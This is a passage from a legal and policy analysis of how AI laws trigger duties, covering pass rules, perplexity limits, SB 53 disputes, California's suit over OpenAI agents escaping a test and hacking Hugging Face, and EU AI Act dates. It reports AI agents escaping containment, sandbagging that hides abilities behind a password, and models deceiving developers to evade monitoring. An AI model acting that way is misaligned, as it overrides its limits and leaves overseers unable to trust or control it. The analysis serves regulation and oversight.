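A developer learns a model's capabilities only after training it, however good the tests are. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes that a law can still impose duties between training and release. A capability trigger can therefore start a duty to run tests before release, but not a duty to protect the model against theft during training, because a thief may already have copied the model by the time anyone tests it.

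### The pass rule

Even if everyone agrees on the test, the tools and the budget, someone must decide how often a model has to succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Its 544 questions are easy for people and were built from ones that some AI model had gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

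If a law used this exam with a pass mark of 90 percent, all five models would be over the threshold on a single try, but the same five models' average would be under it if the law required consistency. The choice of questions would also affect the result, because visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. A developer's lawyer would therefore prefer a test that required consistent success on questions with pictures, while a prosecutor would prefer one that allowed a single try on text questions.

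Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. For a law about dangerous abilities, the best performance is often what matters, because someone looking for a flaw in a bank's software can run a model many times and needs only one working attack. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table gives the results for ten attempts.

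| Chance of success on one attempt | All ten succeed | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 20% | Under 0.1% | 89% |
| 5% | Under 0.1% | 40% |

A model with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt would do poorly on a single-attempt test and even worse under a rule that requires consistent success, but an attacker with ten independent attempts would usually succeed. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem once may do so every time, so repetition helps less. It doesn't help at all if a failed attempt alerts the victim.

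METR's time horizon also depends on a chosen success rate, because it is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at that rate and about 15 minutes at 80 percent. If a statute set a limit in hours without a success rate, courts would have to choose the rate, and for this model that choice could change the measured horizon fourfold.

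### Safeguards when a developer cannot rule an ability out

Developers with full access to their own models have sometimes been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and have applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its own policy required stronger protection for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that the company had not determined that the model had this ability, but could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model.

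Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only ordinary internet resources scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 percent. The model clearly helped with the plans, but the test covered only planning, so Anthropic still had to judge what the difference meant for a real attempt.

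OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The system card stated that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI treated the agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution.

In 2026 the practice spread to other abilities. In February, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* announced that the programming model was the first OpenAI would treat as highly capable in cybersecurity. The company again lacked definitive evidence, this time that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish. That month, Anthropic was similarly unsure whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to doing the work of an AI researcher. Because the threshold for that ability was blurry, the company published the kind of analysis its policy required above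 it. The *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined whether the model might undermine the company's work.

Legislators could turn this practice into a trigger by applying a duty unless the developer can rule the ability out. This would partly solve the problem of proof, because an authority would only need to show that the evidence left reasonable doubt, which is far easier than proving that a model can help a beginner make a weapon. Developers near the frontier could also predict the result better, since they would usually have to assume that the duty applied. But the trigger would be less accurate, because it would also cover models that could not do what legislators feared, and the number of such models would grow as the old tests became too easy to rule anything out.

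The two versions of the rule also give developers different incentives to test. If a duty applies only when a model has an ability, a developer benefits from not knowing whether the model has it, and under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that ignorance might even keep its staff out of prison. If the duty applies unless the developer can rule the ability out, a developer that doesn't know is still subject to the duty and can avoid it only through good tests.

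### What a capability trigger rewards

A developer can avoid a capability-based trigger, but not a compute threshold, by making its model less dangerous. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it did so to limit misuse and not to stay under a legal threshold. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, which was still above its predecessor's 33 percent.

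Removing the material would have taken Moonshot's model out of the law's scope if the pass mark were 85 percent, but would have made no legal difference if it were 50 percent. A single threshold therefore gives developers a legal incentive to remove such material only when their model scores close to it. The result also suggests that removing material has limits, because the model kept most of its hacking ability, presumably through general programming skill.

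Moonshot later published the model's weights, the internal numbers needed to run or retrain it. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates the release to November 4. Other people can now train the model on the material that Moonshot left out. Under the executive order's wording, the legal question would be whether they could do so "easily". A score on the published version would not answer that, so a careful regulator would have to retrain the model and test it again.

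Developers could also lower a model's test score without reducing its ability. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. An authority that saw only the test results would have concluded that the models lacked this knowledge. Detecting this requires access to the model's weights or training records, and perhaps an insider who is willing to talk. An authority enforcing a capability threshold would therefore have to find abilities that a model does not show in tests, whereas one enforcing a compute threshold has to find computation that a company has left out of its records.

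### Perplexity

A recent proposal tries to combine the convenience of a size-based trigger with the accuracy of a capability-based one. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

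Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the measure uses the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens whose actual tokens received the probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

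Measuring perplexity is as mechanical as counting operations. It needs no graders, prompts or supporting software, and the random error is tiny when the text is long. Developers can also predict the result before a large training run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasting the model's final loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, from smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. No test of weapons knowledge or hacking has results that can be predicted so well in advance. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a compute threshold misses. A developer that reaches the same quality of prediction with half the compute gets the same perplexity.

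A legal test based on perplexity would still need detailed rules. Models divide text into tokens differently, which changes their perplexity. For example, a model that splits a passage into 250 tokens with a perplexity of 4 predicts the whole passage as well as one that splits it into 200 tokens with a perplexity of about 5.7. Measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token fixes this. The text also has to be secret and new. Someone must choose what kind of text to use, because a model excellent at predicting computer code may be ordinary at predicting medical records.

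Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity fails to capture much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

The first and last of these objections are connected. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's programming or mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A laboratory that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore stop the original training run and put the rest of its compute into reinforcement learning. The model would become more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness, but one that includes reinforcement learning, as SB 53's does, would at least count the additional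 compute.

Perplexity is also easier to game than most tests, because a developer that wants to stay above a floor only has to make its model's predictions worse, for example by making the model less confident. If the developer lowers the probability the model gives the right word from 90 percent to 60 percent, that word remains the model's first choice, but the perplexity at that point rises from 1.1 to 1.7. An inspector with access to the model could reverse this change. Subtler methods, such as final training that worsens general prediction but leaves useful skills intact, would be harder to undo, so an authority would want to measure the model at an agreed stage of training rather than on release.

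Perplexity also gives no natural point at which AI begins to exceed people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people predicted the next token less well than even a small version of GPT-3, which nobody would call superintelligent. Laboratories would have to choose a limit far beyond human performance and use other evidence to decide which abilities to expect there. Capability evaluations would then help set the trigger instead of serving as the trigger.

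## What happened when these triggers were first enforced?

SB 53 sets no capability thresholds itself, but it gives legal force to those in a large frontier developer's frontier AI framework by requiring the developer to comply with the framework it has written. If the framework promises a safeguard at a certain level of capability, the developer must by law provide it once a model reaches that level.

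Only the attorney general can sue for a fine. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, but excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such excuse for failing to comply. A company that honestly misreads its own framework may therefore be liable for failing to follow it, even if its statements about compliance are excused.

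OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models as "High" or "Critical" in several areas of risk. The company promises not to release a model rated High in any area until safeguards are in place (Fortune, 2026). In the system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, a programming model, OpenAI rated the model just below High in cybersecurity in late 2025 and predicted that later models would soon reach that level. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, which gave a High rating legal consequences. Five weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

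### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) described the case as a possible first test of the Act.

The disputed clause of the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI makes wide internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The safeguards are supposed to stop a model from working against its developer's intentions by deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had rated the model High and released it without these safeguards.

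OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model.

| What is known about a model rated High in cybersecurity | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
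|---|---|---|
| It has long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| It lacks long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Not required |
| Nobody can tell | Safeguards required | Depends on who has to prove what |

The Midas Project's reading follows the text more closely, because the clause ties the safeguards to the cybersecurity rating. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he had read the documents and saw no ambiguity. OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, because a model that can find security flaws but loses track of a task after an hour has less opportunity to act against its developer.

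Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model was autonomous. It told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on proxy evaluations and that internal experts had confirmed this, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

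OpenAI had no definitive evidence on either part of its own condition for applying the safeguards, but it handled the uncertainty in opposite ways. It rated the model High in cybersecurity anyway, while on autonomy it concluded that the safeguards did not apply. Both choices may be reasonable, but the framework would have been much easier to enforce if OpenAI had specified in it how to resolve such doubt.

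It is also unclear whether "treating" a model as High, as a precaution, starts the same duty as the model being High. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI wrote only that it was treating the model that way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune. A prosecutor would quote Altman's admission because the model's capability would be far harder to prove.

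No court has decided how to read an ambiguous framework. American courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favor the state, and an unclear penal law in favor of the defendant, which would favor OpenAI. A framework resembles both, because a private company writes it and the state can impose penalties for breaking it. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it lacked fair notice of a rule it wrote, but it could argue that the state should not fine it for failing to adopt someone else's interpretation.

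The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including the new ones on AI, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Hirst and Hossain reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the office had already announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Lawyers could make most of the case from public documents under the Midas Project's reading, but under OpenAI's they would need technical staff to show what the model could do over long periods.

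### Rewriting the threshold

OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by amending its framework before the release. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year. The developer can make material changes at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and no official has to approve them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

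Suppose a company's framework requires stronger security for any model that scores at least 60 percent on a hacking test, and the company expects its next model to score 65. If it raises the threshold to 70 before the release and publishes its reasons, the new model does not trigger the requirement. If it waits until a month after the release, it has been in breach for that month, even though the model is just as dangerous in either case. The company therefore has almost complete legal certainty, but nobody else can rely on the threshold.

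A false or misleading justification for a change could violate the Act's ban on such statements, and a company that loosened its rules just before a release would expect questions from journalists and employees. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit. These restrain how a company explains a change, but none sets a minimum level of safety.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows that a revision can change what a developer commits to do when a model crosses a capability threshold. Earlier versions committed the company to hold back such a model until the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3, published in February 2026, no longer made that promise unconditionally. It separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put more emphasis on a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic reasoned that if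 one careful developer stopped while others continued, the world could become less safe.

This revision did not automatically change what California could enforce. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, and had kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. A company can therefore keep its ambitious promises out of the document that binds it. The voluntary document still has some legal weight, because a developer that misdescribes how it manages catastrophic risk can violate SB 53 wherever the statement appears.

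A framework can also make the requirements attached to a threshold depend on what competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to ensure that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An outsider who knows the threshold and the model's score might still not know which safeguards the framework requires.

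### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a letter to Altman from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an agent powered by GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, and had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

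The attack revived the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) noted that critics had already questioned OpenAI's compliance with the same misalignment safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex is a different, older model, so the attack does not settle that dispute, but it does show why the safeguards might matter during internal use, before the public has access to a model.

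In August, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company said such safeguards came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". A capability threshold can therefore pause work at a leading laboratory, although in this case the laboratory wrote the threshold, ran the tests and announced the result.

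### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, two months after his office said it was investigating the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

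California is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, according to the complaint's caption. It is not suing under SB 53, although a breach of SB 53 could in principle have served as the "unlawful" practice. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists other grounds: creating a public nuisance, deceptive statements and actions, and developing highly capable models without matching safeguards.

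Bonta has explained why the older laws apply. According to the complaint, as quoted in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026), OpenAI's technology "may be new" but California's laws against public harm and unfair business practices "are not". At his press conference, Bonta compared AI models to cars and toys, which nobody may build or test without proper safeguards if they can hurt people. These remarks do not explain why he left SB 53 out, so treating the omission as a judgment on the Act would be a guess.

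The laws do differ in ways that matter for a case like this one.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable | Large frontier developers, for fines | Any business | Anyone |
| What the state must show | A breach of the company's framework, a misleading statement, or a missing report or document | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | Harm or obstruction affecting a considerable number of people |
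| What the state can obtain | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation, an injunction, restitution | An order to end the nuisance |

SB 53's incident rules also fit the attack poorly. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was reported hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Lawyers could dispute whether a break-in at one technology company met that description. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend the Act to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

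The complaint nevertheless alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which could violate SB 53 if those policies are part of the company's framework. Here the allegation serves as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. To show that, California has to compare what the company told people with what it did. It does not have to prove that a model had crossed a capability threshold or settle what "in conjunction with" means.

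The size of the penalty is uncertain, partly because it depends on what counts as one violation. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation, and California is seeking that sum from each defendant. A defendant would owe $200,000 if each of 80 losses of control is a violation, or $42.5 million if each of the 17,000 actions against Hugging Face is. The injunction may matter more than either sum, since a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

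OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to Barmann's (2026) *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI also says it has published technical reports, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards.

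OpenAI's point about other laboratories has some support. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators, including METR, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A company's use of a practice is harder to call a surprise when the practice is common, but it can still be unfair.

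### Liability without a threshold

Other plaintiffs have also relied on general laws. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to Altman in August cited consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. None represents California, New York or Illinois. Florida had sued in June, and eight states followed on October 14. Four days before California's suit, a group of nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Private groups cannot seek SB 53's fines, but they can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, though only if they have lost money or property themselves.

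These laws have no compute or revenue threshold. A start-up with $20 million in revenue whose agents broke into a hospital's computers could face the same claims as OpenAI, even if its model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. A company also gains little protection by staying under SB 53's thresholds or by following its framework. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct the legislature has clearly permitted, but that conduct is not fair merely because the legislature has not prohibited it. A developer that can calculate whether SB 53 covers it therefore has no similar way to determine whether a judge will find its testing unfair.

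Bonta also had leverage that applies only to OpenAI. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a POLITICO report. The commitments include an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. They need no capability, size or date trigger because the agreement names OpenAI.

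### The planned EU investigations

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters report that month citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) said the Commission had earlier asked how the two companies contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law's scope.

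Both companies are well above the EU's compute threshold, so the dispute is about when their duties begin. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The lawyers argue that an agent that escapes during an internal test is still part of a testing activity, so the Act does not apply to it however much damage it does. Other laws, such as those against hacking, would still apply.

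The exclusion ends when a model goes on the market, so it matters which model the agent used. The agent in the Hugging Face attack ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that OpenAI's duties for that model had begun and also covered the company's internal use of it. That argument is harder to make for the unreleased model. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, but guidelines cannot override an exclusion in the Act.

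The Commission could draw two other arguments from the text of the Act. First, Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from its "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt, though a company could answer that it only requires developers of released models to consider how those models were made. Second, the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Agents that reach the open internet are certainly in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and no one intended to run such a trial in this case.

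Company-written thresholds may come up in Europe as well. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, under which developers of systemic-risk models write a safety framework and define risk tiers by capability. The Commission could compare each company's conduct with the company's own framework, as the Midas Project did in California. But if the research exemption covers the tests in question, the Commission may never make that comparison.

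## How certain is a fixed date?

A fixed date is a more certain trigger than capability or size because nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived, while companies can dispute what a model can do or how much compute went into it. Authorities therefore don't have to prove anything or use judgment to establish that the trigger has been met. But the date determines only when a duty starts, so the rest of the law has to specify who has the duty and what they must do to fulfill it.

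The EU's ban on apps that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026. It comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment to the AI Act better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The ban also covers any other system that could foreseeably and reproducibly make such images, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A company that sells a general image generator has known the date since July, but it must still judge whether its filters are good enough.

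A date also has to refer to an event, such as a product's launch. The AI Act requires systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output in a machine-detectable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's client note *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a system on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply, while one launched on or after August 2 had to comply from the start. Launching an image generator on August 1 instead of August 2 could therefore give its provider four more months to comply.

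| Law | Duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, including systemic-risk models | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models released before then) |
| EU AI Act | Fines for developers of those models | August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems, by use | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |
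| California SB 53 | All | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | All | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | All except audits | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits | 2028 |

### The EU's high-risk rules

The AI Act regulates high-risk systems separately from general-purpose models. A system is a finished application, such as a program that ranks job applicants, whatever model runs inside it. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in education, employment, law enforcement or border control. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a toy.

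Many of the duties are broad. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Companies were waiting for harmonised standards to find out what that means. These are detailed technical specifications from Europe's standards bodies, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules.

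On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone the start. As Euronews (2025) reported, it blamed slow implementation by member states and said that companies needed time to adapt. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, explains the mechanism. The Commission would first confirm that standards or other support tools were available. The rules would start six months later for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and twelve months later for those in regulated products. Two backstop dates limited the delay. For the first of these groups,

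start date = the earlier of (Commission decision + 6 months) and December 2, 2027.

| Date of the Commission's decision | Start for high-risk uses | Start for regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
| March 1, 2027 | September 1, 2027 | March 1, 2028 |
| October 1, 2027, or never | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

### Why legislators dropped the condition

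In March 2026, both of the EU's legislative bodies rejected the conditional start. On March 13, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, chose fixed dates instead. Five days later, two committees of the European Parliament did the same, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions.

The European Parliament's committees proposed a set timeline "in order to ensure legal certainty and predictability", according to the explanatory statement in their report. Parliament's press release on the vote, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, gave the same reason.

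Several governments had made similar arguments in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working paper with comments from 21 member states. Germany agreed that standards should be ready in time but warned that the Commission's mechanism risked "adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty". Estonia and Ireland also asked for fixed dates for legal certainty.

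The adopted regulation does not explain why the condition was removed. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays with standards and authorities. It mentions legal certainty in a neighboring sentence, which says the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time". Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the text through Parliament, said more directly that the omnibus "was about establishing legal certainty by extending certain timelines", according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote. Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules* reported that Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, also promised greater legal certainty.

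The fixed dates are the same as the Commission's two backstop dates, so dropping the condition gave companies no less time to prepare, but it ruled out an earlier start. If the Commission had confirmed the tools on the day the regulation took effect, the rules for high-risk uses would have started in late January 2027. Job applicants and others the rules protect may have to wait about ten months longer so that companies can know the date.

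A fixed date also did not help companies that did not know whether the rules covered them. Arba Kokalari, who led work on the text with McNamara, said in March that companies "need clarity on whether they are high risk or not". The Commission missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on that question. Denmark noticed that a draft of the omnibus would have postponed the guidelines along with everything else, but the final text exempts them.

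### The arguments for and against waiting

The best argument for tying a duty's start to the availability of standards is also about legal certainty, because a company can't do much with a start date if it doesn't know how to fulfill the duty. According to Niestadt, SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the start to depend on the availability of standards and official guidance. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, also supported the link. Two telecommunications associations wanted a full year between the standards and the rules.

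CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. The difference probably reflects the size of the companies. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to interpret a vague duty, so it mainly needs a date to plan for. A company with 20 employees is more likely to need a standard it can follow step by step.

The main argument against the condition is that it let the Commission control the start date. The Commission would have had to find that the support measures were "adequate", and Germany complained that the criteria for this had not been specified. The measures could include the Commission's own guidelines, so it would partly have been judging its own work. It could have declared the guidelines sufficient while the standards were still unfinished, or put off the decision under pressure from industry. Germany wanted the member states to have a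 stronger role if the mechanism was kept.

The backstop dates also weakened the argument for the condition, which would have guaranteed companies time to use the standards only if the standards arrived early enough. If they were still missing in December 2027, the rules would have started without them, as they will under the fixed date.

Austria proposed to keep the original date and delay the penalties instead. Authorities could then have given guidance and ordered corrections before anyone faced a fine. The EU had already done something similar for general-purpose models, whose developers had duties from August 2025 but could not be fined under the Act until a year later. This arrangement lets a company learn what an authority expects without risking a fine. It helps less if the company's contracts with customers require full compliance.

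### Six days before the deadline

The original date remained law until the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk uses were due to start. Finland had warned in February that companies needed to know the requirements well before August.

Legislators separated the AI amendments from a larger package on digital law and fast-tracked them so that the new deadlines would apply in time, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Negotiators expected a deal in late April, but a disagreement over regulated products delayed it, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported. Parliament approved the text on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on June 29, and the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24.

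A well-informed company could have predicted the result, because Parliament's committees and the Council had backed the same dates since March. But the disagreement over products could still have blocked the whole amendment, and the rules for high-risk uses would then have started on August 2 without the standards.

Take a hypothetical company that sells a program for ranking job applicants. If it prepares for August and legislators postpone the rules, it wastes €100,000 on work that it has to redo when the standards appear. If it waits and the rules start on time, it has to withdraw the program and loses €2 million. Let p be the probability of a postponement. Waiting is the cheaper choice when

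(1 − p) × €2,000,000 < p × €100,000,

which means when p is above about 95 percent. A company that put the chance of a postponement at 90 percent should still have prepared, and would most likely have wasted the money.

### Companies that prepared and companies that waited

The Commission estimated that its proposed change to the timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Companies that had already paid for compliance could not get that money back, and some turned out not to have needed the work. The amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI features in regulated products that only assist users or improve performance. It also moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime, so a manufacturer of industrial robots that had prepared for the AI Act now has to wait for equivalent requirements under a separate machinery law, which are due to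 apply by August 2, 2028.

Other preparations remained useful. The law firm DLA Piper advised that companies still have to classify and document their systems, and Lewis Silkin told clients to continue planning. A company that had listed all its AI systems and their purposes would need that list under any timetable.

The postponement also gave companies that had waited a wider exemption. The AI Act exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules start, until their design changes significantly. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, the start moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, so the exemption now also covers those launched in between. Under the amendment's preamble, one lawfully sold unit is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A company could sell the first copy of its hiring program on December 1, 2027 and go on selling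 the unchanged design for years without having to meet the rules.

This exemption makes the date less certain than it looks. If the company updates its program every month, its duties begin with the first update that counts as a significant change, so it can't tell from the date alone when they begin. Spain objected that the exemption would leave such systems without effective oversight. It wanted all of them to comply by August 2, 2030, but the final text applies that deadline only to systems intended for public authorities.

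The postponement also gives companies a reason to doubt the new dates. Those that waited did better in 2026, so more companies may wait in 2027. In that case, more unprepared companies will ask legislators for another delay. The request that the Commission have its support measures ready appears only in the preamble, which is not binding. If the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice between changing the date and enforcing duties that many companies do not know how to fulfill.

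### Is a movable date more certain than a condition?

A date in a statute is hard to move. The 2026 change took eight months and needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council, whereas the Commission could have met the condition it proposed with a single decision. That condition would still have limited the uncertainty, because companies would have had at least six months' notice after the Commission's decision and would have known the latest possible start date.

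The backstop dates in the Commission's proposal were no safer than a fixed date, because legislators could have moved them too. The fixed date in the adopted text is the more certain of the two options the EU considered, because a company has to predict only whether legislators will intervene. Under the proposal, it would also have had to predict what the Commission would decide.

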